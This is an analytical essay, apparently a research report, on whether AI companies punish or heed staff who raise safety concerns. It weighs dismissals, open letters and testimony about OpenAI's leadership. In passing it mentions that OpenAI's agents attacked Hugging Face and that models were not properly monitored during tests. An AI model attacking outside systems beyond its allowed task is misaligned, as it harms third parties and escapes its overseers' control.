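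Suppose, for illustration, that a safety researcher loses her job over a disputed breach at 20 per cent of pathological companies, 15 per cent of bureaucratic ones and 10 per cent of generative ones. The last figure is above zero because even a company that welcomes warnings has secrets to protect. If the three types were equally likely beforehand, the dismissal alone would raise the probability that a company is pathological from 33 to 44 per cent.

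The company's records might show that it had let other people off for the same conduct. Suppose this would be true of 60 per cent of pathological companies with such a dismissal, 30 per cent of bureaucratic ones and 10 per cent of generative ones. Finding such records would then raise the probability of a pathological culture to 69 per cent. Finding that the company dismissed everyone who did this would lower it to 29 per cent, which is less than before the reader had heard of the dismissal. On these guesses, the disciplinary records are much stronger evidence than the dismissal itself, and only OpenAI has them.

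The three researchers say that their conduct was "considered normal last month" and that colleagues no longer know what is allowed. Even if practice did change, OpenAI could have had a reason unrelated to their opinions. The Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, and The Information's story had appeared a month earlier. A company that has just found an apparent spy and knows that someone is talking to reporters may start punishing conduct it used to tolerate. That would be unfair to people who had relied on the old norms, but it would not be punishing them for bringing bad news.

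Suddenly enforcing an unwritten or half-written rule is also hard to describe as bureaucratic, because "justice" in Westrum's sense requires a rule that people could have known about. According to Korbak, the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The escort reveals little, because many companies do this with everyone they dismiss. The explanation is more informative, because leaders can withdraw trust without pointing to a rule, and OpenAI's public statements have relied on the word "trust" about as much as on the policies.

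### Whether the firings made colleagues afraid

Even an entirely justified dismissal can frighten staff, especially if they don't know the reason for it. They have to guess which of their colleague's actions led to it, and a cautious person will stop doing all of them. Someone at OpenAI who heard only that Korbak had lost his job over METR might stop answering METR's emails, even if the reason was one particular document.

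Anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why", Wang wrote in a post that Forlini quotes. The letter also describes former colleagues as afraid to speak. These are second-hand reports from people with a grievance, although the three had worked closely with those colleagues and were presumably still in touch with some of them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has repeatedly denied punishing the three for being outspoken or for working with outsiders. Even if that denial is true, their former colleagues could still be afraid to speak.

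This could be measured without access to personnel files. OpenAI could anonymously ask its safety staff whether they agree with DORA's statement that messengers do not suffer for bringing bad news, and compare the answers with those from an earlier survey, if it has one. It could also count the concerns staff raised through internal channels in the three months before and after October, though a drop might mean there was less to worry about. METR and other evaluators could say whether OpenAI's staff had started replying to them more slowly or vaguely. Their evidence would be especially useful because it doesn't depend on the company.

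OpenAI could also have reduced the fear with little effort by publishing a page of examples showing what safety staff may send to an outside evaluator, whom they should ask first and which apps they may use. The researchers asked for roughly this in their letter. Privacy and the threat of a lawsuit are good reasons to say little about a dismissal, but OpenAI could have clarified its rules without discussing the three individuals.

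### The letter from twenty House Democrats

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. They wanted answers by 13 November to 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal.

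The lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The company could honestly answer no if it believed its own account of each dismissal. A more revealing question would have been how many employees had mishandled information in similar ways over the previous two years, and how many of them still worked there.

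In their letter, the lawmakers call Korbak, Wang and Balesni "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of what is in dispute. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, and the three mostly describe themselves as doing their ordinary jobs. The word fits the lawmakers' other complaint better. They wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. OpenAI's reply of 31 August to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned those warnings.

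OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply to the October letter, though it may have answered privately. Casar's party did not control the House, so the twenty could not force the company to hand over documents. A lawsuit by any of the three could be more informative, because a court can order an employer to produce its policies, messages and records of comparable cases. But many employment disputes end in a confidential settlement, and then the public learns less than it would from a good newspaper report.

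### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had a similar dispute two and a half years earlier. In April 2024, The Information reported that the company had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK noted that the firings followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team.

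Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its most important secrets, and that he had sent it to members of the board after a serious security incident. The company's leaders were unhappy that the board had it, and human resources gave him a formal warning. The leak for which OpenAI later dismissed him involved a different document, a set of ideas about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said such sharing was normal at the time and that he had first taken out anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in the document, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

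He also said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned again. If he remembers this correctly, the company admitted that an earlier message made the penalty heavier, which bears directly on the question of past practice. An employment lawyer could call this ordinary discipline, in which a second offence is punished more heavily than a first. But the first "offence" was telling the board, whose job is to oversee the company, about a security problem. Punishing that would be very close to what Westrum calls suppression, however the second document was handled.

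Aschenbrenner is the only source for the remark. OpenAI later told The New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security. He was fairly restrained in the interview and admitted that he could have been more diplomatic, which makes him somewhat more credible. But he had just published a long essay on AI and had reasons to want attention. Much less is known about Izmailov's side.

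The 2024 case counts partly against the researchers in the 2026 one. After April 2024, everyone on OpenAI's safety staff had reason to know that the company might dismiss people for sharing documents with outside researchers, even documents the author considered harmless. That makes it harder to accept that this sort of conduct was normal until September 2026. Still, OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, and Korbak could reasonably have thought that this changed what he was allowed to say.

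### Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, had opposed the company's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica before OpenAI fired her in early 2026. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that the company's stated reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

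Her dismissal could be unconnected to her objections. An executive can be right about a product and also treat a colleague badly, and a company that receives a complaint of discrimination has to investigate it whatever it thinks of the person accused. Or leaders who wanted her gone may have taken a weak complaint more seriously than they otherwise would have. The order of events would help settle this, because a complaint the colleague made before her objections became a nuisance is harder to explain as a pretext. If several other people opposed the plan just as strongly and kept their jobs, opposition alone was probably not the cause.

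Neither is public, and the colleague who complained has a fair claim to privacy. With only an accusation and a denial to go on, readers should hardly change their view of OpenAI's culture because of this dismissal. She is also a less typical messenger, because the leaders already knew that some users would misuse erotica and disagreed with her about whether to accept the risk.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

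The two best-known cases at Google are older and better documented. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led its Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. Google was already building such models into its search engine. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google staff off it. Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google reveal who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also sent colleagues an angry email about how the company treated women and minorities.

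In December 2020 Google told Gebru it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that parts of the email were not what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent research on reducing the harms it described.

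Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Other colleagues said that people often missed the two-week limit without consequences. If they were right, managers strictly applied a loosely enforced rule to a paper they disliked. This doesn't fully explain Gebru's departure, since she had threatened to leave and managers may have been reacting to the ultimatum. But it does suggest that Google was suppressing the paper.

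More than 2,000 Google employees signed a public protest under their own names, which suggests that they did not much fear their employer, at least when so many others were signing too. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company and promised a review. In February 2021 Google changed its procedures for sensitive departures and for reviewing research, but it did not publish the review's findings.

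On the day it announced those changes, Google dismissed Mitchell, who had publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Axios had reported in January that she had used a program to search her own messages for examples of Google mistreating Gebru. Mitchell attributed her dismissal to speaking up about discrimination and about what had happened to Gebru.

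As with the engineer and the chemist, collecting evidence of mistreatment and removing company documents may have been the same act. A company has good reason to stop people from copying thousands of files, and even one that welcomed complaints might dismiss a manager who did it. But such a company would probably also ask why one of its ethics leaders thought she needed to gather evidence in secret. Both cases are more than five years old and predate Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain. They are therefore poor evidence of how Google DeepMind treats a failed safety test today.

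### A pattern, or the few that became public

Six of these eight people worked at OpenAI. Whether that suggests a pattern depends on how many dismissals would be expected anyway. Suppose a developer has 200 people working on safety and policy and dismisses 1 per cent of its staff each year for misconduct. Over the 30 months from April 2024 to October 2026, it would dismiss about five of them without singling anyone out. If the rate were 0.2 per cent, the expected number would be one, and six would need an explanation. OpenAI has not published how many people it has working on safety and policy or how often it dismisses staff for misconduct.

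Nearly all of those five could also truthfully say that they had raised concerns, because that is what safety staff are employed to do. If nine in ten safety staff have given managers unwelcome news, then about nine in ten of those dismissed for fraud, harassment or carelessness will have done so too. Losing a job a month after reporting a danger would be a striking coincidence for an accountant, but it could happen to a safety researcher in almost any month.

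The six dismissals also amount to fewer than six separate pieces of evidence, because they perhaps came from only three decisions. The press reported Aschenbrenner's and Izmailov's dismissals together, and OpenAI has described a single investigation into the three in 2026. The public hears about the people who object, while someone dismissed for a breach she admits will usually leave quietly, as will someone who accepts money in return for silence. Counting the first kind of case would make the company look better, and counting the second might make it look worse.

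Few of the safety staff who have left OpenAI were dismissed. By August 2024, the press had reported two firings among the company's safety researchers, compared with about 14 departures in the count that Fortune published. A company that wanted to get rid of staff who raise problems could mostly wait for them to resign.

The similarity between the 2024 and October 2026 cases is more informative than the number of people involved. Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all dealt with outside researchers as part of their safety work, all said that this was normal and that they had been careful with sensitive material, and all lost their jobs over the handling of information. OpenAI's leaders may dislike outsiders knowing about its safety problems and use confidentiality rules to prevent it. Alternatively, AI safety researchers may be a small community whose members talk to friends at other organisations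 more freely than any company with valuable secrets would allow. Both could be true. Either way, OpenAI had two and a half years after the Aschenbrenner dispute to give its safety staff a rule they could follow, and three of them say it had still not done so.

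## Open letters and public criticism by current staff

Some current employees of AI developers criticise their company in public. They have more to lose than someone who has already resigned, and outsiders can watch how the company treats them afterwards. Most have signed open letters, which give each person some protection because others sign too. A few have posted under their own names on social media.

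A company may ignore its critics without punishing them, and Westrum classes organizations that neglect messengers as bureaucratic, not generative. Assessing each letter therefore means asking both whether anyone suffered for signing and whether any decision changed.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell anyone. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements allowed staff to complain only to the company itself. They considered whistleblower laws little help, because these mostly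 protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current staff | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former staff | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current staff | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former staff | 1 | 0 |

The four signatories then working at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. The signatories wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". This is direct testimony about what people expected to happen to critics, which is close to what DORA asks about in its survey. But four people can't show how common the fear was at OpenAI, and they signed less than two weeks after the company had withdrawn its threat to former employees' equity, when staff were probably more nervous than usual.

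The signatories gave the public few details. Platformer pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The agreements the signatories were protesting may have stopped them from saying more, so the lack of detail doesn't show that they had little to tell.

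They asked AI companies for four commitments, which have fared differently:

- Companies should drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and should not punish critics through equity they have already earned. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely done this, at least on paper. OpenAI had released most of its former staff 12 days before the letter appeared, so the letter can't take the credit for that.
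- Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. This has happened only in part. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to let staff report catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company, but an internal channel is much less than the signatories wanted.
- Companies should support "a culture of open criticism", as long as trade secrets stay protected. No policy could establish this by itself, and Google DeepMind researchers were still asking in November 2026 for permission to discuss AI's dangers publicly.
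- Companies should not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. No developer appears to have promised this. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel, if one exists, but a company would still be giving up its control over some of its secrets.

The companies' first responses were not very informative. An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Stars and Stripes (2024), but that statement does not commit the company to any of the letter's four principles. Anthropic and Google did not immediately reply to the newspaper, but missing a press deadline is hardly evidence of a company's information culture.

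### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, many more people signed a letter that carried much less risk. *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), signed by employees of the leading AI companies, warned that these companies may be close to automating AI research. It said that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, while competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the whole field.

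The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. The timing helped the letter, because OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

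The list had 1,134 signatories on launch day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison described it in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories from each company with the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

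| Employer | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn headcounts are rough. Another estimate puts OpenAI's staff in 2026 at 4,500, which would raise the share who signed to nearly 8 per cent. The Google signatories also include people outside DeepMind, so DeepMind's share is probably lower than the figure in the table.

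The people at the top of the list were senior figures at the AI companies, not obvious dissidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did several of its other founders. OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta's chief scientist also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

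Signing this letter hardly made anyone a messenger in Westrum's sense, because the leaders who might have resented the news had already signed, and one of the companies had worked on the text. The request went to a government, not to the signatories' employers, and any limits would presumably have applied to competitors too. An OpenAI engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with her bosses, which leaders of any of Westrum's types would allow, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A long list of names might even result from pressure, because staff may worry that a boss who has signed will notice who hasn't.

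Signatures from Meta are slightly more informative, because its staff had less reason than Anthropic's to assume that their chief executive agreed with them. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg was presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. One can hold that view and still support the letter, and 62 Meta employees had signed by the end of the first day. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing, but Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) listed it among the signatories' employers a day or so later, so a few of its staff may have signed in between. Their colleagues may have stayed away out of fear, but they could just as easily have disagreed with the letter.

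The cautious wording also made the letter easy to sign, so signing it took little courage. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and sensible, because it let people with different views sign the same text.

Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". A comment in which an employee considers banning the employer's main business, published under a real name and job title, is better evidence of tolerance than several hundred signatures. But only 70 signatories had left a public comment by the end of the first day, and many of those comments were milder.

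A GitHub user called akrolsmir (2026) kept a copy of the launch-day list. Of its 1,134 signatories, 267 (about 24 per cent) were anonymous, even though their bosses had signed. Fear of an employer is evidently not the only reason to withhold a name. Some signatories were probably trying to avoid online abuse or worried about their immigration status.

That figure is a rough baseline for the Right to Warn letter, which all four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. If each had independently had a 24 per cent chance of hiding their name, the chance of all four doing so would have been about three in a thousand. They probably discussed it with each other, so the decisions were not independent. Still, the contrast suggests that in 2024 they feared more than ordinary publicity.

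It is hard to find a company decision that *Pacing the Frontier* changed. Nolan reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to the concerns behind the letter. But Altman had attributed OpenAI's pause to the attack on Hugging Face, and on 28 August, a month after the letter appeared, the company began training a significantly more powerful model. The signatories had not asked for a pause, so the new training run doesn't mean that OpenAI ignored them. Their request was to the US government, whose answer would be little evidence of how a developer treats its staff.

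### Letters on military use

Staff letters about military contracts are a better test because employees are asking their own leaders to give something up. In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to use Claude without the company's limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same demands (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

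In a passage quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the signatories accused the Pentagon of using each company's fear that the other would give in. A public letter could help defeat this tactic by letting staff at each company see where the others stood. More than 200 people had signed by 27 February. The number later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, even after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shown what could happen to a company that refused.

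OpenAI still made the Pentagon deal that led to Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation. Altman said it included limits on both surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those limits are effective, the signatories got part of what they wanted, though Altman may have wanted them even without the letter. There seem to be no reports of either company punishing anyone for signing.

Google's staff had a clearer success in 2018, when thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The staff spoke freely and changed a decision, although some had resigned in protest and Google may have feared losing more. The company removed the rule against weapons in 2025, which is another reason to attach dates to judgements about culture.

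All of these letters, like most of the resignation statements, object to a policy, so leaders could overrule the objections without mistreating the messengers. The same leaders may respond quite differently to an engineer who reports a broken safety test.

### Two Anthropic researchers who agreed with Coxon

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, two team leaders who still worked there publicly supported parts of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent within a decade. In the full post, which TechSpot reproduces, Hubinger added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have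 one.

Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that employees are more concerned the more senior they are. He thinks companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers only have methods that can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Both researchers mostly confirmed Coxon's description of what insiders believe, and neither accused Anthropic of ignoring or punishing a warning.

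Staff spoke out when Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, a time when lawyers usually want them to say as little as possible. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible blunder or clever marketing through fear. If it was marketing, it isn't evidence of how well Anthropic tolerates criticism from staff. A blunder is more believable, because few investors would be pleased to hear that the company has no plan for controlling its future product. But Hubinger's boss, Amodei, had already given a similar general warning, telling Axios the year before that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going very badly.

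Amodei did not contradict them. He said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), and he published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Nobody seems to have reported any penalty for Hubinger or Marks, though a quiet one, such as being left out of important meetings, would probably not make the news. Even so, the episode is evidence against the idea that Anthropic's leaders punished senior researchers in the autumn of 2026 for saying alarming things in public.

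It is much less clear whether the posts changed anything. Amodei may have done his job as an executive by weighing the criticism carefully and deciding that stopping would be worse, or he may have agreed because it was the easiest way to end the argument. Outsiders could tell which only if Anthropic published what it had reconsidered and why.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the company's safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)". He follows the industry closely, but his judgement draws on public events like this one, so it should not count as separate evidence.

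### Why the companies put up with criticism

Leaders might tolerate public criticism because they want to hear it, or because they need to keep the critics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) gives good reasons to take the second explanation seriously. Very few people can do the most advanced research, and competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Top researchers also get favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to post on X. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation to keep such people.

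Hirschman argued that leaders listen more closely to people who could leave. Critics of one AI developer can find work at another. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed the Right to Warn letter as former OpenAI employees, and two years later both names appear on the *Pacing the Frontier* list as Anthropic employees.

A company's tolerance of public criticism is less informative about its culture when the critic has more bargaining power. Suppose an employee who is easy to replace criticises her company publicly, and that she would go unpunished at 20 per cent of pathological companies, 50 per cent of bureaucratic ones and 80 per cent of generative ones. If the three types were equally likely beforehand, seeing her go unpunished would raise the probability of a generative culture from 33 to 53 per cent. For a star researcher, the chances might be 60, 70 and 80 per cent, because even a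 vindictive boss would hesitate to punish her. The same observation would then raise the probability only to 38 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the types must shrink as punishing the critic does more harm to the company.

Having scarce skills does not protect every researcher from being fired. NPR reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were fired for being outspoken.

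The same bargaining power can also change decisions. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff, who have an obvious reason to take credit, also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Public hostility to AI was also pushing executives in that direction, and OpenAI told Curi that its policy positions ultimately come from what it sees in its own technology.

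The staff's claim is more believable because a less friendly source, a person close to the Trump administration, complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. If that is right, some staff influenced the company's politics in 2026, whatever their managers thought of the message. Influence over a donation or a bill doesn't show that staff could also influence whether the company releases a model that has failed a test.

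Critics whom a company could easily replace would best distinguish the two explanations. Recruiters and sales staff at Anthropic signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names, but their chief executive had signed it too. If a recruiter posted what Hubinger posted, a few weeks before the share sale, and still worked there a year later, that would be much better evidence that Anthropic's leaders welcome bad news.

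## Internal disputes in press reports and court records

An internal email or text message can be better evidence of how a company handles bad news than an open letter written for the public, because the sender expected only colleagues to see it. Many such messages from OpenAI are now public, partly through leaks and partly through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The table ranks the main kinds of source on internal disputes by how well outsiders can check them.

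| Kind of source | How others can check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony and court exhibits | Opposing lawyers question the witness, and lying is a crime | The witness may sincerely repeat a rumour |
| Leaked documents | Journalists can confirm that a document is genuine, and the company can dispute it | The leaker chooses what to pass on |
| Named interviews | Readers can weigh the speaker's motives, and others who were there can reply | Nobody cross-examines the speaker |
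| Anonymous interviews | The journalist knows who is speaking, but readers don't | Two newspapers may have talked to the same person |
| Compilations | Readers can trace each item to its source | Repetition can look like confirmation |

A source's rank doesn't settle whether it is right. An oath makes lying risky, but a sworn statement can still include guesses. In a sworn declaration quoted by Fortune, Todor Markov accused Altman of lying to staff about OpenAI's exit contracts and added that Altman was therefore likely to be lying about other important topics. The second claim is only an inference.

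### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its board was responsible for putting the company's public mission ahead of profit. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who made the decision were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within a week Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

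Toner gave her reasons in a May 2024 podcast interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. By her account, the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked.

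*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

Westrum mostly writes about bad news that staff send up to their leaders, but in this case the leader was supposed to inform the board. If a chief executive reports approvals that a safety committee never gave, the committee's doubts don't reach the board, the only body that can overrule him. Westrum expects power-oriented leaders to treat information this way. But a busy executive could have made the same mistake by assuming that the other two approvals were on their way. Toner said that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, and that the directors lost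 confidence because there were so many incidents.

She also said that two executives told the board in October 2023 about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. Employees, she said, had seen him retaliate against critics and "were really afraid of what might happen to them". She gave no names or incidents in the interview. According to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), she said after the crisis that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic.

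Later testimony seems to weaken one of Toner's complaints. In October 2023 she had published a paper that seemed critical of OpenAI and kinder to Anthropic, and she says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever, who wanted Altman dismissed, later testified that the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member, and that he too had at one point supported asking her to leave. Trying to remove a director for criticising the company would look like suppression, but his testimony suggests that a person could want Toner gone without being vindictive. The alleged lie would damage Altman more than the wish to remove her.

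### What the lawsuit added

Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose went to trial in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits, so the trial produced a lot of sworn evidence about OpenAI's leaders but no finding on which witnesses to believe.

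The best-known exhibit was a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written for the independent directors. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that he had collected evidence for about a year. In an earlier deposition, Sutskever said he did not send the memo to Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever sent it to the directors as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks.

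A chief scientist and co-founder felt he had to do this, which is good evidence of fear at the top of OpenAI in 2023. It is harder to say whether Altman deserved that fear. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer took Sutskever through the memo page by page. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The section closest to Westrum's row on messengers was titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, had apparently attended meetings with Murati and Altman that this section discussed. Sutskever had not asked her about them, or spoken to the other people the lawyer mentioned, because "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

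The memo, Murati's testimony and Toner's testimony overlap, so counting them as three independent accounts overstates the evidence. The memo is largely Murati's account in Sutskever's words, and both of them had talked to the directors. Each of the three people also had some firsthand knowledge. Toner knew what Altman had told the board, and Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run.

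Murati's own testimony includes the item most clearly relevant to safety. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports her saying that Altman once told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no". Sutskever's memo had a section on what seems to be the same incident, with screenshots that all came from Murati. Jason Kwon, whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, would know better than Murati or Sutskever whether Altman's account was accurate. Sutskever did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, eventually went through the review, but if it did, somebody presumably caught the error in time.

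Murati's list of complaints from 30 September 2022 is valuable because she wrote it more than a year before the crisis, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. According to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, the list apparently went directly to Altman. Murati complained of "constant panic" and shifting priorities, asked him to bring his concerns to her ("I don't want to find out from others"), and advised him to "get informed" before deciding that a team was failing. She criticised her chief executive bluntly and still held her job when the crisis came, which counts a little against the idea that Altman punished everyone who criticised him. However, the memo alleges a subtler punishment, and Altman may have kept her because replacing a chief technology officer is expensive.

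Murati called her concerns "completely management related". According to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos, distrust*, she testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, but also that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. Her complaint is relevant to information flow because executives who get contradictory instructions can't pass reliable information to their teams, but it isn't evidence of what happened to researchers who brought bad test results.

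Several witnesses had something to gain or lose. Murati and Sutskever both run their own AI companies. Sutskever's criticism is more believable because he also still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported Toner's complaint by testifying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before ChatGPT's release. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

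Altman disputed the picture of him as dishonest. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his testimony at length. He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal", according to Quartz (2026), and said the directors had given him little justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming.

### The commissioned review

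In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published the following March, the firm held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer. Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

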